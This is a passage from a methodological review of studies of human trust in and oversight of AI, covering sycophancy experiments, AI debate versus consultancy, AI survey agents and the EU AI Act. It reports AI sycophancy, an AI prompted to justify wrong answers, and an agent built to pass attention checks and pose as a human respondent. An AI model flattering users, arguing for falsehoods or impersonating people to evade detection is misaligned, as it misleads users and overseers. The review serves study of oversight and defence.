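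An earlier preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the questions for the first and third experiments. People rated the quality of the response on one item and how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions on another. Ten items from an existing scale measured trust. Four were about performance (whether the model was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous), and six were about morality, including whether it was truthful, was considerate and had integrity. People also rated how right they had been and how much they agreed with three statements about repairing the relationship, such as that they should apologise.

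| Rating | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute with source label, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

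The figures are estimated effects of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the other rating scales from 1 to 7. All effects remained significant after the team controlled the false discovery rate across the outcomes in each experiment.

Each participant experienced one condition and gave one set of ratings, so the ratings were not clustered by person. The samples were also large, though less powerful than the preprint suggests. It sets a target of 800 people to detect a *d* of 0.1, but two groups of 400 have 80% power only for a *d* of about 0.2. Detecting 0.1 would take more than 3,000 people. The shortfall matters little here because the smallest effect on quality, in the third experiment, was about a third of a standard deviation.

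The single question about quality is harder to defend as a measure, because a high rating could mean that the advice was sound, that its tone was kind or that the participant liked the verdict. This ambiguity is partly realistic for a study of training, since developers also collect overall ratings without knowing why a user preferred an answer.

The trust scale is more informative because it separates performance from morality, but some of its items fit the task poorly. People in the first experiment had to rate the model's consistency after reading only one reply. A chatbot that calls someone's behaviour unjustified may also seem less considerate without being less accurate.

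The study had no neutral condition, so it shows that people prefer an AI that supports them to one that criticises them, but it cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. People were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots, so the two groups should have been equally in the right on average, yet their ratings of being in the right differed by about one point. At least one group's average was therefore wrong, but it is impossible to tell from the data which. The first two experiments had an outside verdict, but it was only the opinion of Reddit users.

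The second experiment also tested whether trust ratings track influence. Participants read the same reply labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by 0.56, but had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A warning label could therefore lower trust scores while leaving an AI's influence much the same.

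Participants who imagined being in a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the recipient was imaginary.

### Trust in an answer and trust in the evidence for it

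In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. Each of the 162 participants marked 15 answers, five from each of three articles, as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could consult the full article, a third saw three passages that a search method had selected, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

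Afterwards, participants completed the three-item short form of the Jian scale twice. They rated "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable" from 1 to 7, and then rated the same statements about "the supporting information".

| Average | Full article | Selected passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
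| Wrong answers caught, calculated from the rows above | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI tool | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = .08), but people with AI explanations caught only about half as many errors as people in the other groups. They also accepted about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for people with the full article. Because most answers were correct, this made up for many of the errors they missed.

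Irons and colleagues avoided the clustering problem by calculating one score per person and comparing groups of 54 people. Treating each person's 15 judgments as independent would have given a nominal sample of up to 2,430. However, all the answers came from only three articles, so the study provides less evidence about other material than one might expect from the number of judgments.

Trust in the AI tool correlated at .57 with the share of answers people accepted. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the groups, but the published figures imply a correlation of about .49 among people with the same kind of supporting information. That is higher than in several studies of trust and reliance described earlier. Trust in the supporting information was almost unrelated to acceptance (.06).

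The second use of the scale is hard to interpret because the supporting information differed between groups. Calling an article reliable may mean the journalist got the facts right. Calling selected passages reliable may mean the search found the relevant ones, and calling an AI explanation reliable may mean its reasoning is sound. Similar averages don't show that people trusted the three equally, because nobody tested whether the scale measured the same thing in each group (measurement invariance).

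In the first use, participants who were given AI explanations had also encountered two AIs, one that supplied the answers and another that explained them. Some may have been thinking of the second one when they rated "the AI tool", which could account for part of their higher trust.

The researchers told these participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes disagreed with wrong answers anyway. The low rate of catching errors therefore shows what can happen when people think an AI is checking an answer that it was told to justify. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped participants more, and Irons and colleagues recommend testing explanations that argue both sides.

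### Judging a debate

One proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five conditions. Before and after a debate or consultancy, participants chose which of two statements was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported exploratory research into them.

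| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41% | 51% |
| Correct after | 58% | 49% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The team used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answer. If debate had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split of 19 to 4 would be unlikely (p ≈ .003, or .028 after the team's Holm correction). Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, but not their accuracy, so measuring only confidence would have made the worse method look better.

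A significant improvement in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Based on the printed figures, comparing the groups' accuracy after the sessions gives a p-value of about .25, while comparing how much each group changed gives about .03. The results differ because the debate group started ten points lower. People who happen to guess badly the first time tend to do better if they guess again, which may explain some of the debate group's improvement. The debate participants also earned more on average, at £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48.

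*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides a clearer comparison because its groups started with almost the same accuracy. Among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. The 15.2-point difference in final accuracy was significant (p < .01).

In Carro and colleagues' study, each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so judgments in these two conditions were independent. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small chat rooms, where they could influence one another. The team therefore treated each room as one unit. They calculated the net change in correct answers in each room, then repeatedly flipped the sign of the change in randomly chosen rooms to see how often chance would produce a total as large as the real one. Accuracy barely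 changed, from 63% before discussion to 62% after.

The highest accuracy, 65%, came from combining people's votes in groups of three, weighted by confidence. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had taken part in the debate conditions. The result is useful for choosing a voting method but is not independent evidence that debate works.

### Right answers and the choice of judges

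The four main studies handle repeated judgments better than the food experiment did. Two average each person's judgments, and the other two mostly ask each person to judge only once.

| Study | What it tests | People and judgments | Unit of analysis | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Telling correct output from convincing output | 45 people, at least 250 judgments of each model | Evaluator | Untimed readers and program tests |
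| Cheng and colleagues | Effects of flattery on ratings and intentions | 2,405 people, one set of ratings each | Participant | Reddit users, or none |
| Irons and colleagues | Detecting false answers | 162 people, 15 judgments each | Participant | The source articles |
| Carro and colleagues | Correcting mistaken beliefs | 507 people, one debate or consultancy each | Participant, chat room or voting group | Statements written from published sources |

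When researchers know the correct answers, they can count the errors people miss, which most studies of trust can't do, but those answers need checking too. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and had no subject experts verify them. When sorting participants by their prior beliefs, they treated it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". That depends on whether printed tissue counts as an organ, so a well-informed participant could have been put in the group with mistaken beliefs.

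The errors people had to find also came from different sources. Wen and colleagues used mistakes that models made while trying to complete a task. Irons and colleagues found no mistakes in their AI's original answers, so they asked it to write plausible false answers. This let them control the error rate, but invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones people encounter at work.

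All four studies used narrow pools of judges. Three recruited mainly or entirely from online platforms, and the programmers in the fourth were students. Two teams also removed some of the people most likely to miss errors. Wen and colleagues began with 45 readers and dropped ten after a training phase, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who had rarely opened the supporting information. Both decisions make sense if the aim is to study people who are trying to do the task, but research on oversight needs to cover supervisors who approve output without checking it.

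*Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system. Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which are far less capable than current ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be harder for people to recognise. Measuring this requires new experiments with human judges.

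## Inattentive and automated participants in online studies

Many user studies of trust recruit people through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay them to complete surveys at home. Even with a well-designed scale, researchers cannot see whether these participants read the questions, and can no longer assume that a person is answering them.

### A trust experiment and its failed checks

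Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether written explanations help people understand charts about AI models. Each of the seven charts showed which inputs had influenced a model, such as one that predicts heart attacks or one that finds faulty circuit boards. In August 2026, 128 people from Prolific saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the explained versions first. Each time they saw a chart, participants rated one statement about understanding and one about trust in the model's prediction.

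| Average rating (1 to 5) | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference | Difference in the first half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Both overall differences were significant (p < .001) but uneven across participants. The median participant's average trust rose by 0.14, equivalent to one extra point on one of the seven charts, and a fifth of participants trusted the predictions less with the text.

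The last column covers only the first version each person saw. People who see both versions can compare them, and perhaps guess what the researchers hope to find. Without that comparison, the effect on trust was not significant (p = .40), though the estimate is imprecise and compatible with the full effect. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on trust depends on people seeing both versions.

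The experiment included three attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Ten people failed an arithmetic question, 18 failed a comprehension question, and 41 failed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990. Excluding everyone who failed at least one would have removed 53 people, or 41.4% of the sample.

The team suspected that the date question was faulty. Of the 41 people who failed it, 27 passed both other checks, and the 41 took about as long on the survey as everyone else. The exported data did not include the question's answer options, so the team could not rule out an error in the answer key. Without that question, 26 people (20%) would have failed a check.

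The preregistered plan was to keep everyone who gave complete ratings, and the paper reports no change to that rule. Among the 75 people who passed every check, the effects were slightly larger (0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust). After seeing the data, the team added two analyses, labelled as unplanned, and neither changed the conclusion. One treated the ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers, and the other left out charts whose explanations mentioned how well a model or its users had performed.

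The team also asked Prolific to exclude people with doctorates, yet five participants reported a doctorate and two reported a professional degree, such as in law or medicine. Seven people are very unlikely to have changed the result, but researchers who screen for nurses or loan officers rely on the same kind of participant profile.

Few papers disclose this much detail, including the time participants spent per page. The text about the circuit board has about 200 words, which most people need around 50 seconds to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to answer, compared with 16.0 seconds when there was no text. At least half of the participants therefore cannot have read the text closely, yet this chart had the largest gain in understanding (0.53 points). Some people may have felt better informed just because there was an explanation. In an earlier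 sample of 63 people, who saw texts by an older model, explanations roughly doubled the median time per page. Truss and colleagues mention this discrepancy but do not explain it.

### What careless answers do to a trust scale

Some careless participants choose the same number for every statement, which is called straight-lining. Its effect on a scale depends on whether some of the scale's items are reversed. In this invented example, eight careful people and two straight-liners rate an adviser from 1 to 7.

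| Respondents | Dependable | Reliable | Deceptive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful people | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Two careful people | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Two careful people | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Two careful people | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| One straight-liner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One straight-liner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two straight-liners change the statistics considerably.

| Statistic | Careful people only | All ten people |
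|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two favourable items | .60 | .78 |
| Correlation between the two unfavourable items | .60 | .78 |
| Correlation between a favourable and an unfavourable item | −.80 | −.02 |
| Alpha, all four items after reversal | .92 | .60 |
| Alpha, favourable items only | .75 | .88 |

Among careful participants, the favourable and unfavourable items measure one attitude in opposite directions. Including the straight-liners makes the two kinds of item appear unrelated, and a factor analysis would find two factors. Careless answering is therefore a possible source of the second factor in the Jian scale, along with the wording and order of its items.

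A scale with only favourable items has the opposite problem, because straight-liners make it look more consistent than it is. This may have happened slightly in the experiment with charts, where Truss and colleagues calculated alpha across the seven charts. Alpha for trust was .84 in the full sample and .80 among people who passed every check. The difference is small and could have other causes.

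Careless answers can also shrink the measured difference between conditions. If a fifth of participants give the same rating whatever they see, a true difference of 0.5 points is measured as 0.4. But careless answers can also strengthen relationships between measures. Truss and colleagues report that higher understanding accounts statistically for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). Participants who always gave the understanding and trust statements the same rating would produce such a link automatically. The link was no weaker among people who passed the checks, so obvious carelessness does not explain it. It could still arise if participants based both ratings on a single general impression of each page.

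### When exclusions undo random assignment

Removing careless participants can create a difference between groups that did not exist. Suppose that explanations have no effect on trust in the loan study. Each group has 50 patient people, who rate their trust at 5, and 50 impatient people, who rate it at 4. The group that sees explanations has more to read, so more of its impatient people stop concentrating and fail a check at the end. Removing them raises that group's average trust above the other group's.

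| After exclusions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patient people left | 50 | 50 |
| Impatient people left | 45 | 20 |
| Average trust | 4.53 | 4.71 |

Explanations now seem to raise trust by 0.19 points. Random assignment had made the groups alike, and the exclusions made them different.

Researchers can keep exclusions from biasing the comparison between conditions by placing attention checks before they assign people to them. When a check has to come later, they should report how many people each condition lost and why, and test whether the rates differ. Losing 5 of 100 people from one condition and 30 of 100 from the other would be a clear warning (p < .001). Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because two conditions can lose equal numbers of different kinds of people. It also helps to compare the remaining participants on characteristics measured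 before assignment, and to run an analysis that keeps everyone.

In the experiment with charts, excluding a person removes ratings from both conditions, so the main comparison stays balanced. The first-half comparison is between two groups of people, so exclusions can unbalance it. Among people who passed every check, its effect on trust was 0.28 instead of 0.10 (p = .055). Explanations may have a larger effect on attentive people, but the exclusions may also have made the two groups differ in other ways, and the paper does not report how many people in each group failed the checks.

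Exclusion rates can vary widely even within one project. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants from their bird study but 9.5% from their email study. The exclusion rule also covered participants who left the browser tab more than three times, which people without the model's help may have had more reason to do.

Strict exclusion rules also remove attentive people. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that people's attention lapses even when they watch Netflix, and that one lapse does not mean the rest of a person's answers are poor.

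### An AI agent that passes attention checks

Researchers who use attention checks assume that anyone who answers sensibly is a person paying attention. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test that assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. A program extracts each question from the survey page and passes it to a language model, which plays a person of a given age, education, income and political party and remembers its earlier answers. The program then enters the reply with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors.

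The agent took 20 published attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It usually declined tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. It also answered reversed items consistently, so it would not be caught by the contradictions that expose straight-liners. On one personality scale, its answers had an alpha of .99. To save time, Westwood generated most of these answers without sending them through a survey website, so the pass rate covers only the answers, not the agent's chances of going undetected on a panel.

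The agent's ability to guess the hypothesis is more worrying for experiments. In a replication of a political science experiment, people were 9 points less likely to support a military strike against a democracy than against a non-democracy. The agent's answers differed by 34 points in the same direction, and when asked, it usually identified the purpose of the study. Agents like this would shift results toward the researcher's hypothesis, whereas careless people mostly add noise. If explanations had no real effect on trust, but 5% of a study's respondents were agents that rated trust two points higher with explanations, the average rating would be 0.10 points higher with explanations.

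*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. It also distinguishes between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a survey, and agents that run panel accounts on their own. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so the reply has a commercial connection. The reply also overstates the complaint that Westwood withheld the code. In the draft, Westwood offers the code that generates the answers and withholds only the scripts that submit them.

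### How common AI answers are

Estimates differ because researchers count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one written answer that seemed AI-assisted | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Respondents whom an automated check identified as agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |

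In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and inferred AI use mainly from copying and pasting. They could not confirm that the participants they suspected had used AI, or distinguish those who had used it to polish their own answers from those who had written none of the answer themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, which suggests AI use but does not prove it.

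Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also tested 211 people in person, and only 2.4% failed any of the five tests. This false-alarm rate is probably slightly too low, because the team chose the tests partly for how few of the same people failed them. The 6% failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher. Some failures online may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

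*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* surveyed 5,200 respondents and found that differences in the quality of human answers were a much larger problem than AI agents. Most of the agents it detected resembled older scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, another panel company, has since found fully autonomous agents on its own platforms, after finding none a few months earlier.

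Researchers can also raise false alarms. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a team that had suspected bots in its own Prolific data concedes that the response-time patterns it found could not establish that bots had taken part.

### How well the defences work

| Defence | AI answers it missed | People it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention checks | 99.8% of attempts by Westwood's agent | Attentive people who have a lapse |
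| Zhang and colleagues' five tests | None from commercial agents working alone, but a third of those from one agent with human help | 2.4% |
| Prolific's authenticity check | None of 125 surveys | None of 124 |

Zhang and colleagues try to detect automated participants by analyzing typing rhythm, setting tasks that few people can do, hiding instructions in transparent text that only software reads, and using Google's reCAPTCHA. One specialist who knew the tests in advance built an agent that was never detected by the four tests it faced. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, versus 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Fraud at that cost is unprofitable for now, but the price of AI is falling quickly, and Westwood's agent cost about five cents per survey.

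Prolific's check correctly classified all 124 human surveys and all 125 AI surveys, but these samples leave its accuracy uncertain. Even with no errors in 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. The AI surveys came from only five agents, with 25 surveys each, so they give little information about how well the check detects other agents.

Software that detects AI-written text is a weak defence against automated participants. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that such detectors did little better than chance against agents that simulated an entire respondent, while a combination of behavioural cues worked better. Researchers often rely on their own impression of the writing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-generated answers in their data.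 Only five of the 44 used automated detectors, and 57% excluded the suspect answers.

Efforts to prevent AI use also have limits. Xu and Malkin found no AI-assisted answers among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, but such answers were so rare without the request that chance could explain the difference. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the data.

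Many trust questionnaires consist only of ratings, which leaves typing tests nothing to analyze. Adding one open question would give researchers some keystrokes to examine. Relying on attention checks alone can increase the proportion of agents in the sample, because the checks remove careless people and leave the agents. If five of the 128 respondents in the experiment with charts had been agents that passed every check, restricting the analysis to the 75 respondents who passed would have raised the agents' share from 4% to 7%.

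### Why studies about AI are especially exposed

In that experiment, 95% of participants said they used AI at least weekly, and a more surprising 59% said they used explainable-AI tools that often. Some may have counted any chatbot that explains its answers, and others may tend to choose high numbers. People with that tendency would also rate their understanding highly from the start, leaving less room for those ratings to rise. This could contribute to the finding that people with less experience of such tools gained most from the explanations.

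Frequent AI users can also easily have AI answer a survey for them. Whether they do so is probably related to the attitude being measured in a study of trust in AI, though it may have little to do with the subject of a study of shopping habits. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Mechanical Turk respondents rated it significantly more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86). After the team removed suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant.

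Removing suspect responses also biases the sample. Some of them come from real people who trust AI enough to let it answer for them, and without these people the sample will seem warier of AI than the public is. But if researchers keep the responses, some of the ratings will come from an AI. Experiments on oversight have the same problem. When a participant asks a chatbot whether the AI adviser is right, the experiment is testing one AI checking another instead of human supervision. Researchers can report the results with and without the suspect responses, and run part of the study in person, where they can see who is answering.

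## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and the evidence it needs

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The adviser in the invented loan study would probably be classed as high-risk. Its developer would have to show that loan officers can supervise it, and a trust questionnaire would be the cheapest evidence to collect.

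### What Articles 13 and 14 require

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. In the European Commission's published text, as amended up to 27 July 2026, Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions that cover the system's limitations, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate.

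Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

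The article requires the system to enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. The instructions must include the AI's tested accuracy, but they need only describe the oversight measures. A bank would therefore learn that the adviser is right on 80% of applications, but not how many of its mistakes loan officers typically miss.

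### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

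The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they allow the Commission to limit how it applies to some products if other EU laws protect people equally well. They also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An auditor therefore can't assume that an overseer understands AI just because the employer has met this duty.

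According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing harmonised standards, which companies may use to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Separate drafts cover transparency and oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector.

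DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on reaction times, overload, and functions for overriding or reversing an output. It also lists "Testing for automation bias" separately from awareness of that bias. The testing clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set out a detailed experimental design, but its inclusion suggests that the drafters consider awareness insufficient.

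In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### From legal duties to measurable claims

A study can provide evidence that a legal duty is met only if someone first restates the duty as a claim that could turn out to be false. For the loan adviser, the claims might look like this.

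| Duty | Measurable claim | Study that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output | Loan officers who have read the instructions explain sample outputs correctly | A test with right and wrong answers |
| Understand limitations and detect malfunctions | Officers predict which applications the adviser will misjudge, and notice when it breaks down | A prediction test and a trial with deliberate faults |
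| Remain aware of automation bias | Officers still know about the bias after months of use | Questions repeated during normal work |
| Override the output | Officers reject wrong recommendations and keep right ones | An experiment in which researchers know the right answers |
| Stop the system | Officers halt it safely in the time available | A timed drill |

A questionnaire is a suitable measure of awareness, which is a state of mind, but a loan officer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether it is enough for the law to require awareness instead of regulating the bias itself. They also warn that the bias is hard to prove in a particular oversight system. An officer who approves a bad loan on the AI adviser's recommendation might have approved it anyway. To find out whether the recommendation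 changed the decision, researchers need to record the officer's decision before the recommendation appears, or compare the results with those of a group that works without the adviser.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. The benefit depends on how independent the two people's mistakes are. If each confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes correlate at .5, perhaps because the same blurred images mislead both, both will confirm 12%. A provider would have to test pairs of reviewers on the same images to measure this correlation. The draft standard has a clause on keeping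 reviewers independent.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes of compliance testing. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about overtrust, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could meet every requirement on the list even if its overseers detected no bad outputs. At the other, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.

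Such tests take a lot of work. Suppose a provider wants to claim with 95% confidence that an officer catches at least 90% of the adviser's errors. Even if the officer catches every error, the test must contain at least 29, because an officer who catches only 90% would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the adviser is wrong about 5% of applications, the officer has to review about 580 of them, and more if the officer misses even one error. The results for one officer also show little about others.

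Langer, Lazar and Baum add that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

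### Why a trust score cannot replace an error test

Like Guo and colleagues' framework, signal detection theory distinguishes overseers' ability to spot wrong recommendations from their general readiness to object. Psychologists developed it to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Its usual measure of that ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations questioned) − *z*(share of right recommendations questioned)

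The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the overseer cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

In the following invented example, officers review 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, with each of four versions of the loan adviser.

| Version | Average trust | Wrong ones questioned, of 100 | Right ones questioned, of 1,900 | *d′* |
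|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4.6 | 60 | 190 | 1.5 |
| With a fluent explanation | 5.4 | 45 | 95 | 1.5 |
| With a warning about errors | 4.0 | 75 | 380 | 1.5 |
| With the applicant's savings displayed | 4.6 | 80 | 190 | 2.1 |

Compared with the recommendation alone, the fluent explanation raises trust, and officers miss 15 more errors. The warning lowers trust and helps them catch 15 more errors, but they also question 190 more correct recommendations. Officers are equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones in all three versions. Displaying the savings improves that ability because it gives them information they need to spot a mistake, yet trust is the same as with the recommendation alone.

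A provider that compared only trust scores would choose the fluent explanation, which is the worst of the four for catching errors. In Buçinca's food experiment, people did catch fewer mistakes with the explanation they trusted more. Satisfaction ratings could lead to the same choice if officers enjoyed reading the fluent explanation. Aiming for lower trust is no better, because the extra reviews prompted by the warning may cost the bank more than the errors they prevent.

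### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Legal scholars expect human oversight to correct bias in AI, and *Better together* lists this as one way it is supposed to serve fairness. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this by recording decisions in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

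The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. Their score stood for job performance. For the lending task, each person received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender.

The team then trained AI models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. For each task, a "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, and a "generic" model also used gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% to 92% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, while always predicting "no" would have been 70% accurate. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

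Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Each person saw 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The participants with AI had much of what Articles 13 and 14 call for. They saw the AI's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and its overall grade. The researchers also told the generic group that its AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

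The main measure was the choices themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected the chance of being chosen when the other characteristics were equal. They preregistered their hypotheses, and their statistical model accounted for each person making 12 choices.

| Condition | Effect of gender | Effect of nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
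| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI thus reversed the professionals' gender bias despite the warning. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and this null result is more informative than most because the study was large. If choices by the same person correlate at .05 to .1, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of three to four percentage points in how often people followed the two AIs.

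The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than people who worked alone. However, they were choosing among the same 528 applicants whose results had trained the models, so the advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants.

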